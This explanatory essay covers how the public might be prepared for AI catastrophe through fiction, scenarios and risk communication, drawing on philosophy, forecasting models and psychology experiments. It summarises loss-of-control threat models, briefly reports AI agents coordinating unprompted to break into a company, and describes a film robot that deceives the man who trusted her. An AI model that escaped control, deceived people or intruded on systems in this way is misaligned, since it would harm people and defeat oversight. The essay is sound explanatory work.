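# Preparing the public for AI catastrophe through fiction, scenarios and public communication

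## What it would mean to prepare the public

Preparing the public for AI catastrophe means helping ordinary people understand roughly how AI could cause a disaster, press for measures against it, and respond usefully if one begins. Novelists, film-makers, forecasters, campaigners and civil-defence planners have tried to do this for earlier dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. Whether their methods work for AI is an open question, and the evidence is scattered across philosophy, laboratory psychology, media research, polling and the history of emergency drills.

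Public concern about AI is already high. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents expressed concern about a potential threat to human survival. Many people picture that threat through films. On NPR's *Cineplexity* (2026), a radio segment about killer-AI movies, the presenter Scott Detrow admitted he had thought about *The Terminator* for about two years. WTOP News' *AI might be watching you* (2026) quotes the film's director, James Cameron, as saying, "I warned you guys in 1984 and you didn't listen." Plenty of people watched the film and remember it, but it is much less clear what else listening to his warning would have involved.

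### Catastrophic and existential outcomes

A catastrophic outcome is a disaster that kills or harms very many people but leaves survivors who can respond. An existential outcome is human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future.

Researchers draw these lines differently. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reserve "catastrophic" for risks that affect about 10% of the world's population, some 800 million people, but still allow recovery. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order as examples of catastrophe, and treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk. The first figure is roughly a hundred times the second, though it measures people affected rather than deaths. So two people who both call an AI catastrophe likely may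 have quite different events in mind.

Of the ways AI could lead to such outcomes, three come up most often, and the most discussed is loss of control. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define this as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control either extremely costly or impossible. They argue that a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and an opportunity to do so, such as access to power grids or cloud computers. They separately discuss a slower version, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that they lose control without any system seizing it.

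Misuse occurs when a person or a state directs AI at a harmful end, such as designing a pathogen or attacking a country's infrastructure, and the system does as it is told. Grey and Segerie worry that AI could let one motivated person do what once took a team of experts.

Concentration of power may involve few deaths or none. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how automated armies and bureaucracies could stay loyal to whoever commands them, which would make coups easier. It also describes how a small early economic lead could turn into lasting dominance. A country that is a year ahead of another keeps the same proportional lead if both grow at the same steady rate, but that lead widens if growth keeps speeding up. Grey and Segerie count a stable totalitarian regime as an existential outcome because there is no recovery from it.

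How the public can prepare for an AI catastrophe depends mostly on whether anyone would be left able to respond. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are planning for the aftermath of a major AI incident, most likely a cyberattack that knocks out banking, the internet or even power and water. Households can prepare for such an attack much as they would for a severe storm, by storing water, cash and a battery radio. Nobody would be left to respond to extinction, so the public can prepare for it only by helping to prevent it.

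Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, bases a scheme on this difference. Where regaining control is extremely costly, societies need plans for response and recovery. Where it is impossible, such plans are useless and only work done beforehand can help. Gruetzemacher adds that an irreversible loss of control need not kill everyone. It could leave humanity alive but permanently marginal, with nothing left to decide.

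Coping and preventing also overlap, because measures that help people survive a catastrophe can help prevent extinction. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg's *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* describes three layers of defence: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it reaches a global scale, and surviving it even at that scale. If, to use invented figures, prevention has a 10% chance of failing, the response then has a 20% chance of failing, and the resulting global catastrophe has a 5% chance of killing everyone, the chance of extinction is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. Halving any one of these probabilities halves the risk of extinction, so food stores and emergency radio could in principle reduce it as much as better prevention does. This holds for disasters that unfold in steps, but the later layers would help far less against a capable system that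 took over quickly and then worked against the survivors.

### Why AI catastrophe is hard to prepare for

People preparing for an AI catastrophe have no past one to learn from, unlike a town on a flood plain with old water marks on its walls. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the difficulty of preparing for unknown future incidents as a basic challenge for anyone planning a response. Smaller incidents can show planners what kind of behaviour to expect. Geoff Brumfiel, a science correspondent, told NPR listeners that some 1,200 AI agents had coordinated to break into the company Hugging Face while carrying out a task, without being instructed to. But such an incident gives planners little idea of what the same behaviour would look like at the scale of a continent.

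The probability is also uncertain, and past cases cannot settle it. According to Bengio and colleagues, some experts find human extinction through loss of control plausible, while others hold that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. A weather service can check how often storms followed its forecasts of a 70% chance, but nobody can check a probability of extinction that way.

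Experts also dispute the timing. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence from before December 2025, that AI systems lacked the abilities that loss of control would require. Later that year, Entrepreneur reported that many industry insiders expected a large-scale AI-driven attack within six to twelve months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet, but Greg Notch, a security executive, called the idea "far-fetched". Timing matters in preparing the public because people forget drills and tire of alarms. Anyone who issues a public warning faces a choice much like the "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe for governments: acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

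### Four stages of preparedness

It helps to divide preparedness into four stages and to measure each separately, because success at one does not guarantee success at another.

Awareness means knowing that the danger exists. A person has reached this stage if they can describe Skynet, the military computer that starts a nuclear war in *The Terminator*, and have heard that some scientists take the risk of losing control of AI seriously. Worry is a sign of awareness, and pollsters can measure it easily.

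Accurate belief means having a roughly correct idea of how a catastrophe could happen, how likely it is and how soon it might come. Someone who expects robot soldiers is aware of the danger but may overlook a system that does its damage through computer networks. People may also misjudge how fast AI will progress. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a forecasting panel in which the American public expected slower progress than AI experts did in 71% of the cases where the two groups disagreed about future capabilities. This stage is the hardest to measure because the correct answers aren't known. Researchers have to compare the public with experts, who disagree among themselves and may be wrong.

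Demand for policy means wanting particular measures and being ready to push for them. The Quinnipiac University Poll found 86% support for independent safety standards for AI companies. But agreeing with a pollster takes almost no effort, so a vote, a letter to a legislator or a donation is stronger evidence of demand.

Capacity to act means that people and institutions could do something. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), a proposal for measuring how well a country would withstand AI-related harm, uses the term "coping capacity" for the resources and systems that absorb a shock and help a society recover in its immediate aftermath. Examples include a hospital that can run on paper records and generators after an AI-driven cyberattack, and a family that knows where to find official instructions when the phones are dead. The Singapore Consensus adds the ability to recognise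 AI-made propaganda, scams and fake content, which people need before any disaster. Rehearsal can also build capacity, but only in those who take part. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, described exercises in which the company's teams work through a range of scenarios. These exercises prepare OpenAI's staff but do not prepare the public.

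For existential outcomes, the last stage, capacity to act, has to come before the event. It means, for example, a regulator with the legal power and technical skill to halt a dangerous project, and citizens who can hold that regulator accountable. People do not have to go through the stages in order. A family that stores water for hurricanes is partly ready for a blackout caused by AI, even if no one in the family has ever thought about AI.

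### Fiction, scenarios and risk communication

Fiction can make an AI catastrophe vivid. Detrow said the playground scene in *Terminator 2*, with a nuclear blast over Los Angeles, "always freaked me out". Brumfiel chose the ending of *Ex Machina*, in which a sympathetic robot leaves the young man who trusted her locked in to die, and the audience realises that it never knew what she was thinking. Few technical papers could convey the opacity of an AI system so quickly. But a screenwriter's job is to tell a good story, and it doesn't have to be accurate. *Terminator 2* gives an exact time for Skynet becoming self-aware, 2:14 a.m. Eastern Time on August 29, but doesn't offer it as a forecast. The machines of *The Matrix* farm human bodies for energy, which, as Brumfiel complained, makes no thermodynamic sense.

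A scenario is a written account of a possible or likely future that shows, step by step, how one event could lead to the next. For example, a company automates its research, the new systems improve faster than anyone can inspect them, and a government hesitates. Readers can look for a step they doubt or a point where someone could have intervened. If the writer gives a step a date or probability, it becomes a forecast that others can score later. Scenarios borrow freely from fiction, and critics have pointed this out. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in The Week's *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?*, called the scenario *AI 2027* "a work of fiction, not a work of science".

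Risk communication, which includes official warnings, brochures, expert statements and drills, gives people probabilities and instructions. A good flood warning has both, telling residents that the river will probably top the wall tonight and that they should move upstairs. People who warn about AI struggle with both. On the programme where Detrow and Brumfiel talked about films, NPR replayed a warning from the AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon that even a tiny chance of an AI system going rogue would be grave, because such a system could dominate humanity. The clip included a vague probability but no instructions for listeners.

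### How to read the evidence

Bengio and colleagues include public education among the measures that could make societies more resilient, but report that little concrete evidence exists on how well most such measures work for AI. Much of the usable evidence comes from studies of other dangers, and researchers have gathered it in very different ways. They might ask, for example, whether a film about an AI takeover makes people more willing to support regulation.

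In a randomised experiment, researchers might recruit 2,000 people and randomly assign each to watch either the film or something unrelated. This makes the two groups roughly similar in age, politics and earlier worries. If their answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the film is the likely cause. The method's weakness is that the setting is artificial, since participants are usually paid to watch and often answer within minutes.

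In a before-and-after survey of a film's effect, researchers question the same people twice, without a comparison group. Support may rise because of the film, because of an AI scandal in that week's news, or because the first questionnaire set people thinking.

A natural experiment relies on an accident that sorted people into groups roughly at random. If hills block the television signal to some villages on the night of the broadcast, researchers can compare those villages with neighbours that received it. The comparison fails if the villages behind the hills were poorer or more conservative to begin with.

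A case history reconstructs one episode from diaries, minutes and interviews. A historian may find that a minister saw a film on Sunday and ordered a review on Monday, and may trace the steps between, which an experiment on strangers cannot do. But historians write about films that seem to have changed something, and films that had no effect leave no such records, so case histories are a poor guide to how often a film has any effect.

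Experimenters usually report the size of an effect in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. Suppose people rate their support for regulation from 0 to 100, with an SD of 20, and the film's viewers average 54 while the comparison group averages 50. The effect is (54 − 50) / 20 = 0.2 SD, which researchers usually call small; a gap of 10 points, or 0.5 SD, would be medium. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 SD means about 58% of viewers score above the comparison group's average, compared with 50% if the film had no effect. The two groups still overlap almost completely, and a randomly chosen viewer will be more supportive than a randomly chosen non-viewer about 56% of the time.

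How far to trust such a figure depends on the number of participants. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from about −1.5 to 9.5 points, so the film may have had no effect. With 1,000 in each group, it runs from about 2.2 to 5.8 points, and luck alone is an unlikely explanation.

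## Philosophical arguments about imagining disaster

People usually learn to take a danger seriously by living through it or watching others do so, but nobody can learn from extinction that way. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that democracies would struggle to take drastic action without public support, and that they could not wait for a visible demonstration of the danger because the demonstration might itself cause extinction. Public support therefore has to come from people imagining the disaster. Günther Anders, Hans Jonas and Jean-Pierre Dupuy all argued, for different reasons, that people should deliberately picture the worst.

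### What people can make and what they can imagine

Anders, a German philosopher who campaigned against nuclear weapons, thought that technology such as the atomic bomb let people do far more than they could imagine, whereas the reverse had been true for earlier generations. In *Commandments in the Atomic Age* (1957), he wrote that a person can repent one murder and perhaps imagine ten, while killing a hundred thousand people presents no difficulty at all. He thought people were less restrained by their feelings as the scale of the deed grew.

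Günther Anders argued in *Reflections on the H Bomb* (1956) that human emotion has a limited range, as hearing does, and that some actions fall outside it. He also argued that the division of labour hides the result from those who produce it. So many people contribute to a nuclear explosion, each doing a specialised job conscientiously, that none of them feels responsible for it. An AI company could work the same way, with one engineer cleaning data, another speeding up the chips and a manager setting the release date.

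Anders wanted people to stretch their "moral imagination" through repeated exercises until their fear matched the danger. The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) quotes his instruction to "frighten thy neighbor as thyself". He rejected the idea that the bomb was a matter for politicians and generals. He observed that people who are not allowed to meddle in a problem soon conclude that they need not worry about it. He also considered everyone equally incompetent when the end of the world was at stake. That claim is only partly convincing for AI, because engineers know more than the public about how a system might fail. But their knowledge gives them no special authority over how much risk everyone else should bear.

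Anders offered no measurements and admitted that he did not know whether the exercises would work. He thought that emotional capacity might be fixed and that only repeated attempts could settle the question.

Political Theology Network's *Technological Totalitarianism* applies Anders's gap to the "powerful AI" that Dario Amodei of Anthropic describes, which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Anders's readers knew what had happened at Hiroshima but lacked a feeling equal to its scale. AI poses a further problem, because people who try to imagine an AI catastrophe do not know which event to picture and may become very afraid of the wrong one.

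### Fear as a way of finding out

Jonas, a friend of Anders from their student days, gave fear a more definite role in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. He started from a dilemma that Dupuy and Grinbaum (2005) explain in *Living with Uncertainty*, their essay on nanotechnology. Modern technology sets off processes so large that people have a duty to foresee the consequences, but so complex that they cannot, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible.

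Jonas responded with a "heuristics of fear", a way of using fear to discover what we value. People often find it hard to say what they value, but they recognise it when they picture losing it. Franzini Tibaldeo (2015) argues in *Heurystyka strachu* that this is how fear can teach. For example, someone with no particular view about AI and politics might imagine a country where an automated army obeys one man and no election can remove him. They may then discover how much they care about being able to vote a government out.

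Jonas also drew a rule for decisions from this. As Dupuy and Grinbaum summarise it, he thought that weighing probabilities is irresponsible when the stakes are so high, and that people should instead focus on the worst case and make sure it never happens.

Applied literally, a rule to avoid the worst case would forbid almost any innovation, because someone can nearly always describe a path from a new technology to ruin. Forbidding the technology also has a worst case. In *Au-delà du principe de précaution*, Sunstein (2010) raises this objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against grave dangers before the science is certain. He argues that regulation always creates risks of its own, so a strong principle prohibits the regulation it demands. A ban on advanced AI, for example, might prevent a takeover but also prevent the discovery of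 a vaccine that would have stopped a pandemic. Bostrom (2002) wanted superintelligence early partly because it could reduce other dangers, and he counted a permanent halt to technological progress as an existential disaster in itself.

Bostrom also considered what follows from ranking actions only by their worst outcomes. Some risk of extinction remains whatever people do, because a cosmic accident could destroy the Earth at any moment, so every action has the same worst case. He concluded that under this rule we should all start partying, since the best action is whatever would be most enjoyable if the end were near.

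A milder rule avoids this result. Godard, in *Le principe de précaution n'est pas un catastrophisme*, distinguishes precaution, which means taking possible threats into account early, from a rule of abstention that demands certain proof of safety. France's Barnier law of 1995 states the principle as a call for "effective and proportionate" measures at an acceptable cost. Dupuy and Grinbaum, who quote it, object that nobody can say what is proportionate to damage that nobody can estimate. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to a ban. Jonas's argument for fear is more convincing when he treats it as a method of discovery than as a rule for decisions. Picturing the worst can show people what they stand to lose, but to decide what to do, they still have to compare it with the worst that could result from the alternatives and consider how likely each is.

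### Treating the catastrophe as certain

In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse* (2005), the French philosopher Dupuy argues that disbelief is a bigger obstacle than uncertainty, because people can know a catastrophe is coming and still not believe it. He cites the philosopher Henri Bergson, to whom war with Germany seemed both probable and impossible until it broke out in August 1914. Bergson then marvelled at how easily it had become real. Dupuy adds that successful prevention makes the problem worse, because a catastrophe that never happens continues to seem impossible and the effort to stop it looks wasted.

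He finds a way out in a parable by Anders, retold in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*. Noah is tired of predicting a flood that nobody takes seriously, so he puts on mourning clothes and walks into the city. When the crowd asks who has died, he answers that they have, and that it happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to his workshop and offers to help build an ark, so that the prediction "may become false".

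Dupuy's "enlightened doomsaying" turns Noah's trick into a method. People ordinarily think of time as branching, and a warning describes a branch that they can still avoid. Dupuy proposes thinking of time as a loop. People take a certain future as fixed, look back at the present from there, and react in ways that produce that future. He gives the example of post-war French economic planning, which tried to create an image of the future attractive and credible enough for people to bring it about.

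An attractive forecast can confirm itself in this way, but a frightening one contradicts itself if people believe it and prevent the catastrophe, because the future they took as fixed never arrives. Dupuy addresses this by adding the phrase "barring an accident". He wants people to picture a catastrophe repulsive and credible enough that they will prevent it, except for a small probability, ε, that they fail. The remaining risk keeps the catastrophe part of the future and gives people a reason to keep working to prevent it. If ε were exactly zero, he argues, the deterrent would stop working.

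One can agree that people dismiss abstract dangers without accepting Dupuy's loop in time. "This will happen unless we change course" makes sense in ordinary branching time, and Dupuy acknowledges that warnings normally take this form. His argument for the loop depends on the psychological claim that people act only on disasters they regard as real and fixed, which he supports with historical examples but no tests.

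Some of his own evidence counts against his argument. He and Grinbaum cite the researcher David Fleming, who found that communities tend to recognise a risk only to the extent that they think solutions exist. If Fleming is right, people may be less willing to believe in an AI catastrophe when a doomsayer presents it as certain. Noah's carpenter, by contrast, could work on an ark. It is also dishonest for a campaigner who privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% to present it as certain. Doing so may increase demand for policy, but only by giving people a false belief.

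### Forecasts that defeat themselves

The contradiction that troubled Dupuy often occurs in a milder form, the self-defeating prophecy, which is a prediction that fails because people believed it and acted on it. *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) begins with the biblical prophet Jonah, who predicted that Nineveh would be destroyed. The inhabitants repented, and the city survived. Dupuy mentions traffic reports, which warn of congestion on one road and so persuade some drivers to take another.

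A small model shows how this works. Suppose a disaster has a 40% chance of happening if nobody gives a warning. A forecaster then publishes a probability p, everyone believes it, and people take precautions in proportion. The risk falls to

0.4 × (1 − p)

If the forecaster publishes 40%, which was correct until that moment, the risk falls to 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%. If the forecaster publishes 24% instead, people relax a little and the risk rises to 30.4%. Further corrections give 27.8% and then 28.9%, and they approach the one number at which the forecast equals the risk. That number is the solution to p = 0.4(1 − p), which is 2/7, or about 29%.

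| Published forecast | Risk once people have responded |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 24% | 30.4% |
| about 29% | about 29% |
| 40% | 24% |
| 70% | 12% |
| 100% | 0% |

Mathematicians call a forecast that stays correct after people react to it a fixed point. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) used a theorem about fixed points to show that such a forecast can exist. The theorem requires people's response to change smoothly as the forecast changes. Suppose instead that the risk of a disaster is 40%, and that a government will order an evacuation, cutting the risk to 10%, only if the forecast is 30% or more. Any forecast below 30% is then too low and any forecast of 30% or more is too high, so no published forecast can be correct.

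Dupuy and Grinbaum make this kind of agreement between forecast and outcome the test of an acceptable public prediction. In the smooth model, only a forecast of 29% passes. But a forecast of 40% leaves people safer, and a forecast of 100%, if believed, removes the danger completely, though it is the least accurate in the table. A forecaster who wants to prevent the disaster should therefore publish a higher number than one who wants to be right. The first row also illustrates Dupuy's point about ε. A forecast of no risk cannot come true, because people would take no precautions and the risk would return to the full 40%.

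An honest forecaster can avoid the conflict by giving two figures, 40% if nobody acts and 24% if people respond as expected. Acting on the warning cannot prove the first figure wrong, because that figure assumes nobody acts. Similarly, a 10% chance of extinction from AI means something very different if it assumes that governments do nothing than if it already accounts for what they are likely to do.

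The model also shows how easily people can misjudge a warner afterwards. Dupuy complains that warners get no thanks if the disaster comes and ridicule if it doesn't. Jonas called the ridicule unjust, because "To have been wrong may have been their merit." In the model, when people believe a warning of a 40% chance of disaster, no disaster follows in 76 cases out of 100, so a forecaster who was right about the danger and helped to reduce it will usually look like an alarmist.

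If no disaster follows a warning, that is still some evidence against the warning. Suppose the warner put the risk without a warning at 40% and a critic put it at 4%. If people believed the warning and took precautions that cut the risk by two-fifths, the chance of no disaster was 76% on the warner's view and 97.6% on the critic's. An observer who started out undecided between the two should end up about 56% confident in the critic, which is far from refuting the warner. If everyone had ignored the warning, the chances would be 60% and 96%, and the observer should be about 62% confident in the critic. It is therefore fairer to judge warnings by their outcomes when people ignored them than when they heeded them.

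Jonas was careful to write "may", since any alarmist can claim afterwards that the warning prevented the disaster. The strength of that claim depends on evidence that somebody acted on the warning and that the action could have stopped the disaster. Even a well-supported claim may not preserve the public's trust after several false alarms.

Dupuy compares judging a choice by what was known when it was made with judging it by how it turned out. If two thirds of the balls in an urn are black, betting on black is right even if a white ball is drawn. But people judge a drunk driver who kills a child more harshly than one who skids across an empty crossing. Dupuy thinks humanity's choices about technology are like the driver's and can be judged by their outcomes. A forecast is more like the bet, so it is fair to judge it by what the forecaster had reason to believe at the time.

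Warnings of extinction cannot be scored against outcomes, because anyone left to judge them will find that humanity survived, whether the risk had been 1% or 90%. Bostrom cautions against inferring from humanity's survival so far that our species is hard to kill off, because observers will always find themselves on a planet that escaped extinction.

### Fiction as evidence

People told to imagine an AI catastrophe often think of a film. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky complained in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) that more than half the time he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, the first response was to mention *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. The fallacy in his title is drawing conclusions about the real world from events invented for a story.

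Unlike a forecaster, who can spread belief over many possible outcomes, a storyteller has to choose one. Yudkowsky parodies a story told in probabilities, whose hero, boarding an alien spacecraft, has a 30% chance of carrying a titanium sword and a 20% chance of carrying an iron crowbar. Each detail an author adds makes the whole story less likely to come true, but readers can feel that it becomes more likely, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. A short label such as "*The Matrix*" makes all those details look like a single idea.

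He measures evidence in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. Identifying one possibility among 2¹⁰⁰, roughly a 1 followed by 30 zeros, takes 100 bits. After 98 bits, only four possibilities remain, and choosing among them is easy. Nearly all the work goes into finding the few possibilities that deserve discussion, and people who begin by asking whether AI will keep humans in capsules have skipped that work.

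Yudkowsky argues that people reason from films even when they know them to be fiction. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, when Skynet was due to start its war in the Terminator films. But people cite that war in arguments as if it had happened on another planet and the only question were whether it would happen here. The films also turn the discussion into one about whether humans or machines would win a battle, so hardly anyone asks how differently various kinds of AI might behave.

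Bostrom had described a related distortion, "good-story bias". If people's sense of what is realistic comes partly from films and novels, they will overestimate the likelihood of futures that make good stories. A plot usually needs conflict, heroes, and an enemy the heroes have some chance of beating. Sudden human extinction without warning has none of these, so few films depict it, and it comes to seem far-fetched. Bostrom advises lowering one's confidence in exciting scenarios and raising it in boring ones. For AI, the boring ones would include a gradual loss of control that never leads to a battle.

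Readers who know about the bias know which way to correct for it, but not how far. Bostrom introduced it as a supposition, and he described the research on how people perceive risk as messy. Some stories also have no heroes who win. His reference list includes *On the Beach*, Nevil Shute's novel about people in Australia waiting for radioactive fallout to kill them. An exciting scenario isn't false because it is exciting, so a film about robot soldiers is not evidence for or against their arrival.

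Both arguments leave room for a more modest use of fiction. A story can show that something is possible, or how it might work, without being evidence of how probable it is. The critics and philosophers use invented examples this way themselves. Readers can follow the reasoning about Noah's carpenter or the hero with the 30% sword without believing that either existed. Similarly, *Ex Machina* can give a viewer the idea that a machine might act friendly for as long as it needs someone's help. Researchers can look for that behaviour in real systems, and once they do, the argument no longer depends on the film. The idea in *The Matrix* that machines could use humans as batteries fails the same kind of check.

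Readers have to check whether a story's events are plausible, because an author controls all of them and can include a step that would never work in reality. Yudkowsky allows that an author's choices deserve some weight. For example, the novelist Vernor Vinge wrote about a highly advanced traveller who had lost most of his hardware, and Vinge may have been expressing a forecast about brain-computer interfaces or only meeting the needs of the plot. The weight such a choice deserves depends on how the author made it. A writer who works out a likely mechanism and then finds characters to fit it gives readers better evidence than one who picks the most thrilling of fifty possible futures. Ten stories with different mechanisms, some of them dull, would also prepare an audience better than ten versions of the same robot war, though people would still need another source for the probabilities.

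## Laboratory studies of imagination and judged probability

Anders and Jonas wanted people to picture disaster so they would feel its weight and recognise what they stood to lose. Psychologists have studied the narrower question of whether picturing an event changes how likely people think it is. Their experiments were about elections, illnesses, floods and diplomatic crises, so they apply to AI catastrophe only by analogy.

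### Picturing an event

The usual explanation starts from the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked some students how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and asked others the same about seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place. Every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" in sixth place, so the second estimate should be at least as large as the first. The median estimates were 13.4 for "-ing" words and 4.7 for words with "n" in sixth place, presumably because "-ing" words are easier to think of.

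Imagining an event can make it easier to bring to mind, even if it has never happened. Before the US presidential election of 1976, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who had imagined a Carter victory then rated it more likely than those who had imagined a Ford victory. Kitzmann and Mistele point out in *The Availability Heuristic* that the students knew the scene was hypothetical. Cinema audiences likewise know that a film is invented. Carter won, so the exercise made expectations more accurate in one group and less accurate in the other.

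Carroll's second experiment gave a weaker result. He asked 93 undergraduates to imagine a good or bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups did not differ in the season record they predicted. In both experiments, Carroll also asked some students to explain how the imagined outcome might happen, and their predictions matched those of students who had only imagined it.

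Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) extended the finding to people's own lives. Volunteers who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. The researchers then gave some homeowners information about cable television and asked others to imagine themselves enjoying it. About 47% of those who imagined it later subscribed, compared with about 20% of the others. This is rare evidence that imagination can change behaviour as well as opinion. But the homeowners imagined something pleasant that a company was offering to sell them, and people who imagine an AI catastrophe have no such obvious next step.

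*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review of this research, proposes that people imagine a possibility by temporarily assuming it is true and checking how well it fits what they know. While they do so, they look for supporting facts and neglect the alternatives. This would explain why imagining an outcome makes it seem more likely, without relying on ease of recall. For example, someone who imagines an AI system shutting down a power grid may remember news reports about hackers but not think of the engineers who might notice and disconnect the system. If this account is right, films and scenarios raise confidence in one outcome partly by keeping others out of mind, and audiences would judge better if they also worked through a future in which the grid kept running.

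### When the picture won't come

Trying to imagine a danger that is hard to picture can make it seem less likely. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012; first published in 1985), students read about an invented disease. Some read about symptoms that were easy to picture, such as muscle aches and headaches, and others about vaguer ones, such as disorientation and an inflamed liver. Students who imagined having the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease. Those who tried to imagine the difficult ones thought it less likely than students who had only read about them. They seem to have taken their difficulty as a sign that the disease was improbable.

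People can make the same inference when they try to list reasons. The review *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* describes an experiment in which Rothman and Schwarz asked people to recall either three or eight behaviours that raised their risk of heart disease. Among those with no family history of the disease, people who recalled eight felt less vulnerable than people who recalled three. Recalling eight was hard, and they apparently concluded from the difficulty that their risk could not be great.

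It is similarly hard to imagine how a machine far cleverer than any human might defeat humanity. Most people will be unable to picture it when a campaigner asks them to, and some may therefore judge such a defeat unlikely. A robot soldier is much easier to imagine. If the disease results carry over to AI, films would raise the judged probability of the catastrophes that are easiest to film, and abstract warnings could lower the judged probability of the rest. Bostrom's good-story bias would skew judgments in the same direction. But nobody in these experiments was judging AI, and a skilled writer can make a strange mechanism easy to follow.

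More recent experiments have cast doubt on the basic effect. Bø and Wolff (2020), in *I Can See Clearly Now*, expected that imagining a specific personal episode would reduce psychological distance, or how remote an event feels in time, place, likelihood or relation to oneself. They recruited 170 people, with an average age of 22, from the psychology faculty at the University of Bergen. Half imagined scenes such as driving on a flooded road or bathing in a lake full of dangerous bacteria. The other half thought in general terms about how floods and extreme temperatures might become more common. On a scale from 1 to 7, the first group rated their personal risk from floods at 4.75 and the second at 4.89, a difference that chance could easily produce. The two groups' ratings for extreme temperatures and for climate change as a whole were also very close. An earlier experiment of theirs, on terrorist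 attacks, also found no effect.

These null results are weaker evidence than they seem. Bø and Wolff asked how risky it would be *if* participants experienced more floods, so the answers reflect how bad floods would be more than how likely they are. Both groups rated climate change at about 6.5 out of 7, which left little room for an increase. The imagining group reported only slightly more vivid thoughts than the other group, and the sample was large enough to detect a medium effect but could have missed a small one. In an earlier study they cite, which did measure perceived probability, imagining future environmental problems made those problems seem more likely and led to more environmentally friendly behaviour.

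During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers at Duke University tried to make people's sense of risk more accurate rather than higher. Volunteers imagined a scenario involving the virus and its consequences, and were also given facts about the actual risk. According to MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks*, the changes were still present three weeks later. One of the researchers, Shabnam Hakimi, said the aim was to give people "the tools to decide what to do". The method depended on local infection figures to correct people's guesses, and no such figures exist for the risk of an AI takeover.

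### One detailed story

Imagining the series of events in a scenario can lead readers into the conjunction fallacy, where added detail makes a story seem more likely. The whole series can never be more probable than any one event in it, because whenever the whole series happens, each event happens too.

Tversky and Kahneman tested whether professionals would make this error at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. The 115 participants were mostly analysts from industry, universities and research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the probability of both this suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high. Tversky and Kahneman put similar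 questions to 245 students about a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people.

| Event in 1983 | Estimate for the event alone | Estimate with a cause added |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of US–Soviet relations (cause: invasion of Poland) | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30% fall in US oil consumption (cause: sharp price rise) | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America (cause: earthquake in California) | 2.2% | 3.1% |

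The forecasters may not have been as illogical as the table suggests. Each saw only one version of a question, and someone who had not thought of Poland might reasonably have raised their estimate after reading about it. If so, the first group's mistake was a failure of imagination, and a good scenario would make beliefs more accurate by showing readers a route they had missed.

This defence does not work when people see both statements together. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second option was chosen by 58% of them. When the age was attached to an unrelated man instead, the share fell to 29%, so the link between age and heart attacks seems to have caused much of the error. People apparently let how well age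 explained a heart attack influence their judgement of whether both were true. Critics have suggested that people interpret such questions differently from the experimenters, for example by reading the second statement as "a heart attack, given that he is over 55". Tversky and Kahneman asked another group to estimate that probability, and the average answer was 59%. Students who had made the error had given the second statement an average of 45%, so they had not just answered the other question instead.

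Motives have a similar effect. Students read about a secretive importer under police investigation and ranked what the police might conclude. For half of the students, one possible conclusion was that he had killed an employee, and 23% ranked this above his being a drug addict. For the other half, it was that he had killed an employee to keep the victim from talking to the police, and 50% ranked this higher than drug addiction. A screenwriter who gives a rogue AI an understandable reason for attacking humanity may likewise make the attack more believable, although specifying a reason excludes attacks that happen for other reasons.

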